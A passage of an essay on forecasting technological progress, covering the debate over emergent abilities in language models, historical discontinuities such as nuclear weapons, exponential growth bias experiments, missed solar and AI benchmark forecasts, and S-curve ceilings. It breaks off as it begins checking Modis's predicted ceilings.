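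In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, mostly three-digit addition and subtraction, until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

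One test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without major design changes, and it did better than guessing, so GPT-3 had failed because it was too small.

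Wei and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might appear in the same way. They also recognized that a test that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss had been improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They didn't think this fully explained the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice with no intermediate steps.

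*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed the objection into a theory. If a model gets each token right with probability p and the answer has L tokens, its chance of a perfect answer is roughly p^L, so the score can seem to leap while p rises smoothly. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate change in a different way, because a model scores 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. A tiny shift in probability can therefore flip the result.

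"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined whether sudden jumps in ability come from how models are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance seemed to jump with model size when only fully correct answers counted. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens were wrong, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with size. Even under the stricter score, the smallest models beat chance once the test had many more questions, because the shorter test had too few to detect their rare successes.

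They then reviewed a large collection of published results and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the results used those scores. More convincingly, the LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also created "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsher score.

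Smooth scores are not always the better guide. If answers are scored by the number of wrong digits, 9,237 counts as nearly right when the correct answer is 4,237, even though it is off by 5,000.

Smoother scores did not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on two large sets of exam questions, scored by accuracy and by two smoother measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. On all three, performance began to improve only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain point.

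Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) complicated this picture in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the probability a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, was closely tied to training computation for about 90% of questions. When the team compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, this fell to about 40% of questions. A model's choice also depends on the probability it gives to particular wrong answers, which fluctuates as models grow. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability.

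Earlier charts left out the variation between models of the same size. Developers usually train only one model of each size, but two can turn out differently because training starts from random numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models rose gradually. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method did not cause the split. The one real threshold was that no model with fewer than three layers learned the skill, but most models succeeded only at sizes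 well above that.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten copies of each of five small models during training, using simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump came at a different time in each copy, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with the model learning an attention pattern, meaning which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers transplanted patterns from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the ability.

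This finding comes from small models and simple skills, so it's unclear how far it carries over to the largest systems. Among 2026 reviews, *Agentic Large Language Models* still calls the suddenness contested, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that test accuracy often follows simple trends under controlled conditions but frequently departs from them in realistic ones.

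The mirage theory seems right about arithmetic, the best-known example, but too sweeping as a general account. A skill can appear abruptly in a single model. The chance that a model has a given skill changes much more smoothly, and so does the average over many models. But a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can't afford to repeat it a hundred times to find the average, so it sees only one result.

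Even where the mirage theory is right, the consequences need not be gradual. If only a working program or a completed attack matters outside the laboratory, the strict score is the relevant one, and its jump is real in practice. The smooth measures can still give advance notice. Someone who tracks errors on each step can see a jump in finished tasks coming, provided they know roughly how many steps the task has.

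### Jumps off the trend

Sometimes the underlying quantity itself jumps. The fullest study of such cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), which aimed to learn whether AI might jump too. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public to look for inventions that might have broken a trend, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. Because they went looking for jumps, their totals are an upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

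They measured each jump in years of progress on the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the machine arrived 95 years early. If a trend had been growing exponentially, they extended the exponential instead of a straight line. They called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress, and robust if they judged that no reasonable continuation of the old trend would have included it.

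*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these occurred in 12 of the 38 trends studied. Ten events caused them, and the paper describes each one.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
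| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
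| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new superconductor, YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Many famous inventions did not produce large jumps in progress. The researchers found no sudden change in the trend of American syphilis deaths after penicillin, partly because deaths had started falling fast slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Chess programs, particle accelerators and transatlantic cable capacity improved smoothly. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Across all the trends, large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress.

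The size of a jump depends on which curve researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which made it 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But warships had been growing hyperbolically, with ever shorter doubling times, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. That curve also reached infinite size in the late 1860s, but it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

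Two of the jumps happened when an improving technology crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could cover at least 1,600 miles in one flight. When they managed it in 1919, the record jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The threshold is even clearer for ballistic missiles. They fly unpowered most of the way, so their range depends on their speed, and any missile able to cross the Atlantic must travel at around 7,000 knots or more. Grace concludes that someone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. The record for Atlantic crossings alone gave no warning, because it included no rockets until one broke it.

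Other jumps happened because somebody decided to pay for them. Grace suspects that the Paris Gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had wanted it, since its shells were small and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Technological trends would not have predicted either one. People could see the ship being built at a yard on the Thames, but that gave warning of only that ship, and armies hide their guns while they are developing them.

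The trend in explosive power gave almost no warning of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, or two doublings. In 1945 the figure reached about 4,500 times, another eleven doublings at once. The energy came from nuclear fission, which physicists had discovered only at the end of 1938, and a bomb needed a minimum mass of material to work at all. The United States developed the bomb in secret, spending about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The warning came about six years ahead, in physics journals rather than in records of explosives. Grace's team found no clear jump in the cost of a given amount of explosive power, so a chart of value for money could have looked unremarkable in the year that one plane became able to destroy a city.

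Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists took the accepted theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and within a year another ceramic did so above 90 kelvin. The first discovery was not far above the old temperature trend, but it surprised theorists, and it provided only about a year's warning of the second.

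A jump may also be a warning that faster progress will follow. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. Record superconducting temperatures rose by 0.4 kelvin a year before a jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, it would be a mistake to extend a trend from its new level at the old slope, because progress will probably be faster in the next years too.

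## Why people forecast in straight lines

Jumps as large as the atomic bomb are rare. Most technologies stay close enough to a trend that anyone could forecast them by extending it on a chart. Kurzweil assumes that people instead expect the present pace to continue. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1970s by studying exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging by intuition.

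### Five numbers from 1975

The first published experiment appeared in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They showed people a pollution index for five successive years, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before. In some conditions, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the value the psychologists counted as correct.

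Wagenaar and Sagaria mistakenly gave the target value as 25,000, and later researchers repeated the figure. The correct value is e to the tenth power, or 22,026, so their target was 13.5% too high, and a few people who seemed to guess too low had not. A more serious problem is that Wagenaar and Sagaria assumed, without saying so, that pollution follows an exponential curve, which five numbers cannot establish. A fourth-degree polynomial, a formula with powers of time up to the fourth, passes through the same five points and gives 4,353. Someone who expected pollution to level off could reasonably have answered lower still.

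The objection weakens the 1975 result but doesn't fully explain it. A tenth of 25,000 is 2,500, well below even the polynomial's answer. In later experiments Wagenaar told people that nothing would hold the growth back, and most still guessed far too low.

### The size of the error, in formulas

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a formula that Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restate. Where the true quantity after x years is e^(bx), people answer as if it were

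(α · e^(βb))^x

Here b is the growth rate, and a person with α = β = 1 makes no error. The number β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. It was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. The number α reflects a general readiness to give large numbers, and it accounted for most of the differences between people.

If α is 1, a β of 0.2 is the same as believing that the doubling time is five times the actual one. With that β, the forecast for the pollution index after five more years is about 400, while the exponential gives 22,000.

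That belief is still exponential, only too slow. The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, wanted a formula that also covered people who ignore compounding altogether. If one dollar earns interest at a rate i for t periods, their formula for what a person expects to have at the end is

(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α) · i · t

When α = 1, the formula gives the correct answer, and when α = 0 it gives 1 + i × t, which is linear growth. For values in between, the result is as if only a share α of the interest earned further interest.

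Levy and Tasoff estimated α for a representative sample of Americans, using ten questions and paying people for accurate answers. About a third of the sample had an α of zero. The median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1, although people answered online and could have used a calculator or asked a friend. Three-quarters gave exactly the right answer for a single period, when there is nothing yet to compound. This is evidence against the older formula, which predicts an error even for a single period.

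When Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe the same model, they write it as a weighted average of the correct answer and the linear one:

α · (1 + i)^t + (1 − α) · (1 + it)

The two formulas give very different results over long periods. A quantity growing at 7% a year multiplies about 29-fold in fifty years. A person with an α of 0.6 expects a 19-fold increase under the weighted average and a 9-fold increase under Levy and Tasoff's formula, while linear growth would give a 4.5-fold increase. This person's guess never drops below 60% of the true value under the weighted average, but under Levy and Tasoff's formula it becomes a smaller share of the true value every year, because the part that compounds grows at less than 7%.

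### Are they really straight lines?

People are good at extending straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue the trends in scatterplots. The participants' linear extrapolations were precise and largely unbiased, but they made errors when the trend was exponential.

But people who misjudge an exponential are not always extending a straight line. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students a version of the pollution problem with falling numbers, in series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, whose value five years later is 3. Extending the last step in a straight line would give a number below zero after one year. The students did much better than people had with rising numbers. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the answers were about right. Timmers and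 Wagenaar suggested that people estimate growth from the gaps between successive numbers. That would make a falling series easier, because its largest gaps are among the numbers people have already seen, while those in a rising series are still to come.

This explanation implies that people will forecast less growth when the same rise is shown with more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, showing 128 psychology students the same rise from 3 to 148 as three, five or seven numbers. The true answer was about 8,100. A rival theory held that people fit the simplest polynomial through the points, which would give forecasts of 737, 2,625 and 4,035, closer to the true answer as the numbers increased. Instead, the answers were about three times lower with seven numbers than with three, presumably because the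 gaps between neighbouring numbers were smaller. Jones (1984) continued to defend the polynomial theory in *Perception of inflation*, using another researcher's data. If the students' result holds outside the classroom, daily figures for a growing danger may alarm people less than monthly ones.

### Guesses about an epidemic

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and the growth they implied was 45.7% less than the real growth. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, although their guesses for the early days were higher. The task tested memory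 as well as intuition, since anyone who had not followed the news would have had to make up the earlier figures.

Schonger and Sele posed a more abstract problem on 25 and 26 March, about an imaginary country where 974 people had an infectious disease. Their 227 participants were almost all students at Swiss universities, mainly in law, medicine, architecture and other fields outside science and engineering. Half were told the daily growth rate and half the doubling time, and everyone had to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. They also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the epidemic from a fast pace to a slower one.

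| Question | True answer | Median guess, growth rate given | Median guess, doubling time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow epidemic: 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast epidemic: 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the fast epidemic | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

If the fast epidemic had grown in a straight line, adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, it would have reached about 8,600 cases. The median guess of 15,000 was not far above that. The other group's 256,000 is 1,000 doubled eight times, when the correct number of doublings was ten. The typical student given a doubling time therefore seems to have used the right method but miscounted or given up near the end.

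The last row of the table matters most for policy. Of the students who saw growth rates, 94% underestimated how many infections the measures would prevent. Most gave a smaller number than their own answers to the other two questions implied. Schonger and Sele call this mitigation bias, and it makes early government action against a danger that keeps doubling look barely worthwhile.

The students were aware of the problem. At the end, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times said that most of the others would have guessed too low.

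### What improves the guesses

Stating growth as a doubling time instead of a percentage raised the median guess for the fast epidemic 17-fold, but that guess was still only a quarter of the correct number. People can easily work out the doubling time themselves by dividing 70 or 72 by the percentage.

Working in steps also helps, if people already know the growth factor. In another of their studies, Lammers and colleagues told everyone that American cases were doubling every three days and asked for the number in 15 days. People who were also asked to estimate the number for every third day along the way gave final figures 2.7 times as high as the others did, and were more willing to support social distancing. In Wagenaar's experiments, going year by year made no difference, but there people had to work out the factor from the numbers, and working in steps does not correct a wrong factor.

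Lammers and colleagues also found that a three-sentence warning corrected part of the error in guesses about recent cases. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria explained exponential growth to some participants and found no improvement, and a graphical lesson did not help Levy and Tasoff's participants. The coronavirus warning may have worked because it included the doubling time. People also had more reason to pay attention.

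Logarithmic scales improve forecasts but make case numbers harder to read. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023), 95 Lithuanian students saw charts of invented case counts for three countries. Asked which of two other countries' paths the Czech Republic would follow, 96% chose correctly with a logarithmic scale and 60% with an ordinary one. But when they read off the number of cases on a given day, 86% were right with the ordinary scale and only 42% with the logarithmic one, because many took the halfway point between 100 and 1,000 to be about 500. When they predicted a future number, they guessed too low on the ordinary scale and too high on the logarithmic one. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people, predictions from logarithmic charts were close to the true values, while the worst underestimates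 came from ordinary charts of an advanced epidemic.

A pocket calculator helps less than people expect. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, had business students answer 14 questions about savings and investments, first without a calculator and then with one. The students overrated the accuracy of their unaided answers, yet on average they offered more for the calculator than it was worth to them. A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, but a person who doesn't know which formula to use will still get the wrong answer.

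### Official forecasts of solar power

The history of solar power suggests that professional forecasters can also make the mistake of forecasting in straight lines. Their reasons may differ, since calculators, charts and colleagues who check their work might protect them from the bias.

The International Energy Agency advises the governments of mostly rich countries. The main scenario in its 2009 *World Energy Outlook* had the world's solar capacity rising from roughly 20 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts by 2030, which is linear growth of about 11 gigawatts a year. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, fourteen years early, and installed more than 70 gigawatts that year. By the end of 2024 the total was above 1,800 gigawatts.

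The agency raised its figures in later editions but still forecast nearly flat yearly installations. Auke Hoekstra, an energy researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew a widely shared chart comparing these forecasts with actual installations. Each edition's forecast is a nearly flat line that starts higher than the last, while the curve of actual installations climbs away from all of them.

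The agency's defence is that its main scenario is not a forecast. The scenario shows what would happen under the policies that governments have already adopted or announced, and governments kept adding more support for solar power. This defence is fair, because counting only those policies would produce a flat line even if everyone at the agency understood exponential growth. But after several editions had missed in the same direction, the agency could have learned from the misses, and the distinction did not help readers who took the scenarios for forecasts.

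*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), by Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. A steady percentage fall is exponential, so the modellers were not thinking in straight lines, but their average rate was about a sixth of the true one. The similarity to the β of 0.2 that Wagenaar found for number series is probably a coincidence, since many of the models limited how cheap solar panels could become or how fast companies could install them.

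Cheap, low-emission electricity from solar power was a beneficial surprise, but it still caught people unprepared because power companies need years to build the transmission lines that connect new solar farms.

### Forecasting tournaments on AI

AI offers a stricter test, because forecasters have predicted scores on specific benchmarks that can be compared with the actual results. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022 and in the three years after that.

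| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems for school pupils | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on the MATH benchmark was about 7% when the forecasting contest opened. The forecasters expected slightly more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva model reached that level three years early.

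The forecasters missed how much language models would gain on MATH from more computation and from training on mathematical text. On a test that gives no credit for a nearly right answer, such gains can show up all at once. Exponential growth bias alone does not explain the error, because a test score cannot double for ever when it stops at 100%, and in 2021 MATH was so new that it had no trend to extend. The same forecasters predicted progress on video well and were too optimistic about progress on altered images.

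From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, and 80 experts on particular risks, including AI. Both groups predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

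The institute scored the short-term questions that year. For the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had on average given a probability of 9.7% to what happened. The experts had given 24.6%, so knowing the field helped, but they also underestimated progress. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with clean electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and companies to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were. So these forecasters did not generally underestimate technology. The scores also gave little guidance on the risk of human extinction, the tournament's main subject, because people who did well on the short-term questions held no distinctive view of it.

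Forecasters seem to have adjusted since. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked several hundred people to make predictions about AI in 2025. On most benchmarks, their typical forecasts were much closer to the actual results than the 2021 forecasts had been, but they still greatly underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue.

### Doublings that stopped

The opposite error, expecting rapid growth to last too long, is just as easy to find in energy forecasts. In 1973 and 1974, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it had about 350. Nuclear capacity had been doubling every two or three years in the early 1970s, much as solar capacity did later. The agency allowed for growth to slow to a doubling every four years or so, but the actual slowdown was far greater.

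Most exponential trends in ordinary life eventually level off, so people who habitually forecast less growth than the trend implies will often be right. The habit is a mistake in an experiment where the researcher has promised that the growth will continue, but outside the laboratory, where nobody makes that promise, a low guess may reflect sensible doubt about the trend rather than a failure to understand it.

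Even when a technology keeps doubling, people can expect too much of it at first. Kurzweil said in 2001 that they overestimate what is possible in the short term because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate the long term because they ignore exponential growth. Expecting steady growth can also make early forecasts too high. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects a technology to improve 1,024-fold in ten years, but imagines the improvement arriving at an even pace. After five years she expects a 512-fold gain and sees a 32-fold one. The coronavirus guesses were also too high at the start of the week, though they were too low by the end. Because she assumed steady growth, the forecaster has good reason at the halfway point to think her forecast has failed, and she may abandon it even though the technology is exactly on course to meet it.

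## How long exponential trends last

A low forecast for a growing technology is sensible if the technology is near its limit, but a mistake if it is still far below it. Forecasters can seldom tell which is the case, because growth towards a limit looks almost exactly exponential until the technology is a good part of the way there.

### The S-curve and its ceiling

The standard equation for an S-curve adds one term to exponential growth:

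x' = r · x · (1 − x/K)

Here x' is the amount x gains per unit of time, r is the early growth rate (the k of the earlier formulas) and K is the ceiling. While x is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. At 5% of the ceiling the bracket is 0.95, so the quantity grows only 5% more slowly than an exponential would. At half the ceiling it grows at half its early rate, and after that each year's gain is smaller than the one before. If x starts at x0, the solution is

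x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x0 − 1) · e^(−rt))

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, and engineers measure it for six years with errors of around 5%. Two forecasters fit S-curves to the measurements, one assuming a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000.

| Year | Measured | Curve with ceiling 1,000 | Curve with ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
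| 1 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7.70 | 7.94 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 6 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| 10 | | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | | 970 | 24,700 |
| 20 | | 999 | 91,300 |

The lower curve misses the measurements by 3.9% on average and the higher one by 4.2%, a difference too small to justify choosing one over the other. Yet by year 20 their forecasts differ by a factor of about ninety. Real forecasters would be worse off, because they would also have to estimate the growth rate r, and a slightly lower r affects the early numbers in much the same way as a low ceiling.

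Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data from an S-curve reveal much about its growth rate but very little about its ceiling. They also describe S-curves that are perfectly exponential up to half the ceiling and then begin to slow. Even infinitely many exact measurements below that point could not determine the ceiling. Similarly, when a product spreads first among enthusiasts, their purchases may reveal nothing about whether anyone else wants it.

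People who fit S-curves too early tend to put the turning point close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point moved with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, but he was wrong that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters kept announcing an imminent world peak while production rose. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper predicted that the Covid-19 pandemic would peak that October and infect 14 million people in all. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times that many cases.

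### Records of dozens of technologies

If the data from one young trend are little help in predicting where it will level off, the best remaining evidence is how long trends have lasted in general. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues assembled the Performance Curve Database, which gives the yearly cost and output of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they fitted six proposed laws to the data up to then and compared the forecasts with what happened.

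One of the six was a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplane production. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

The two laws agree whenever total output grows exponentially. If cost follows a · e^(−mt) and total output y follows b · e^(gt), then eliminating t makes cost proportional to y^(−m/g), which is Wright's law. Output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case in the database. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later comparison, shows that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

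How long a trend will last depends on whether time or experience brings costs down. If time alone does, the trend can continue after the market is full, but if experience does, it continues only if total output keeps doubling at a steady pace. When a factory sells the same number of units every year, each doubling of its total output takes twice as long as the last, so under Wright's law its costs would fall more and more slowly.

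Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 66 technologies. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount for 53 of them, at very different rates.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
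| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

The other 13 included petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation. Chemicals and solar modules also improve exponentially, so Kurzweil was too cautious when he limited his law to information technologies. But a doubling time of decades would give almost anyone time to react.

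Farmer and Lafond also worked out how quickly forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, meaning that each year's surprise stays in the price for good. For a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of past changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the surprises, which add up over time. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so a twenty-year forecast misses by about nine times as much as a one-year forecast, measured in logarithms.

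Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Once they allowed for good and bad years coming in runs, the errors grew much as the formula predicts. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no clear bias. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, as one would expect if some trends were beginning to level off, though few of the series were long enough to check.

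Both collections probably make trends look more durable than they are. The researchers used whatever data they could find, and people rarely keep decades of cost records for a product that stopped improving and disappeared. Many of the chemical series end in the early 1970s because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

### Trends that stopped or slowed

The aircraft speed record doubled steadily for decades, then stopped rising. The official record for aircraft that take off under their own power rose from 26 miles per hour in 1906 to 2,193 in 1976, doubling about every 11 years. The American SR-71 spy plane that set the 1976 record still holds it. If the doubling had continued, the record would now be about 50,000 miles per hour, twice the speed a spacecraft needs to escape Earth's gravity.

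Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster even earlier. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised about as fast as today's airliners. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, had only about a hundred seats, and made a sonic boom that kept it from flying at full speed over land. Engineers knew how to build faster aircraft, but airlines couldn't operate them profitably. A forecaster who considered only physical limits would have greatly overestimated how fast airliners would get.

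Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, doubled about every 2.7 years between 1971, when Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 steps per second, and late 2004, when speeds reached 3.8 billion. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 billion in short bursts, less than one doubling. Growth slowed because smaller transistors had stopped using proportionally less power, so faster chips overheated. According to *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, Kurzweil plotted clock speed among other trends in his 2005 book. Clock speed had already stalled when the book was published.

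The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, however, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Computing per dollar began to improve more slowly in 2004, but someone who tracked only clock speed would have thought that progress had stopped.

DNA sequencing has sped up, stalled, and sped up again. The US National Human Genome Research Institute recorded the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funded.

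| Period | Cost of one genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to April 2012 | $7 million to $5,900 | 5 months |
| April 2012 to April 2015 | $5,900 to $4,200 | 6 years |
| April to July 2015 | $4,200 to $1,400 | 2 months |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,400 to $525 | 5 years |

The sudden fall after 2007 came when the centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The second fall, in 2015, followed another new generation of machines.

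Sequencing a genome cost about $4,000 in January 2014. If the cost had fallen by 57% a year from then on, the rate in Farmer and Lafond's data, it would have been less than $4 by May 2022, but it was $525. Under their formula, that forecast was very uncertain, because sequencing was the most erratic technology in their collection. Over eight years, a typical error was at least twentyfold in either direction.

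A trend can also pick up again after people have written it off. In The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil chose points that fitted his curves. A pessimist, he wrote, could go from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to some failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier didn't find that convincing either. Launch costs have since fallen far, and *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study with data to 2025, dates the faster decline from about 2010.

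### Modis and the search for ceilings

The physicist Theodore Modis, who helped Kurzweil group his historical milestones, became one of his most persistent critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) says there are no exponentials in nature, only S-curves that people see in their early stages. He then tries to estimate how much growth remains once a trend becomes important.

When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, it differs from the matching exponential by 15%, and Modis thinks nobody could confuse the two after that. He argues that a process below about 10% of its final size cannot have a serious impact on society, and compares it to a seedling that rabbits can still eat. So by the time a technology has such an impact, it can grow only by a further factor of roughly 7 to 14, which he considers too little to be alarming.

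The 10% rule is the weak point, because serious harm can begin at a level far from a tenth of the ceiling. Britain went into lockdown in March 2020 when only a few per cent of its people had caught Covid-19. Modis supports the rule with American oil, world population and transistor counts, but in each case he first fitted a ceiling and then judged when the trend had begun to matter.

His ceilings can now be checked against what happened:

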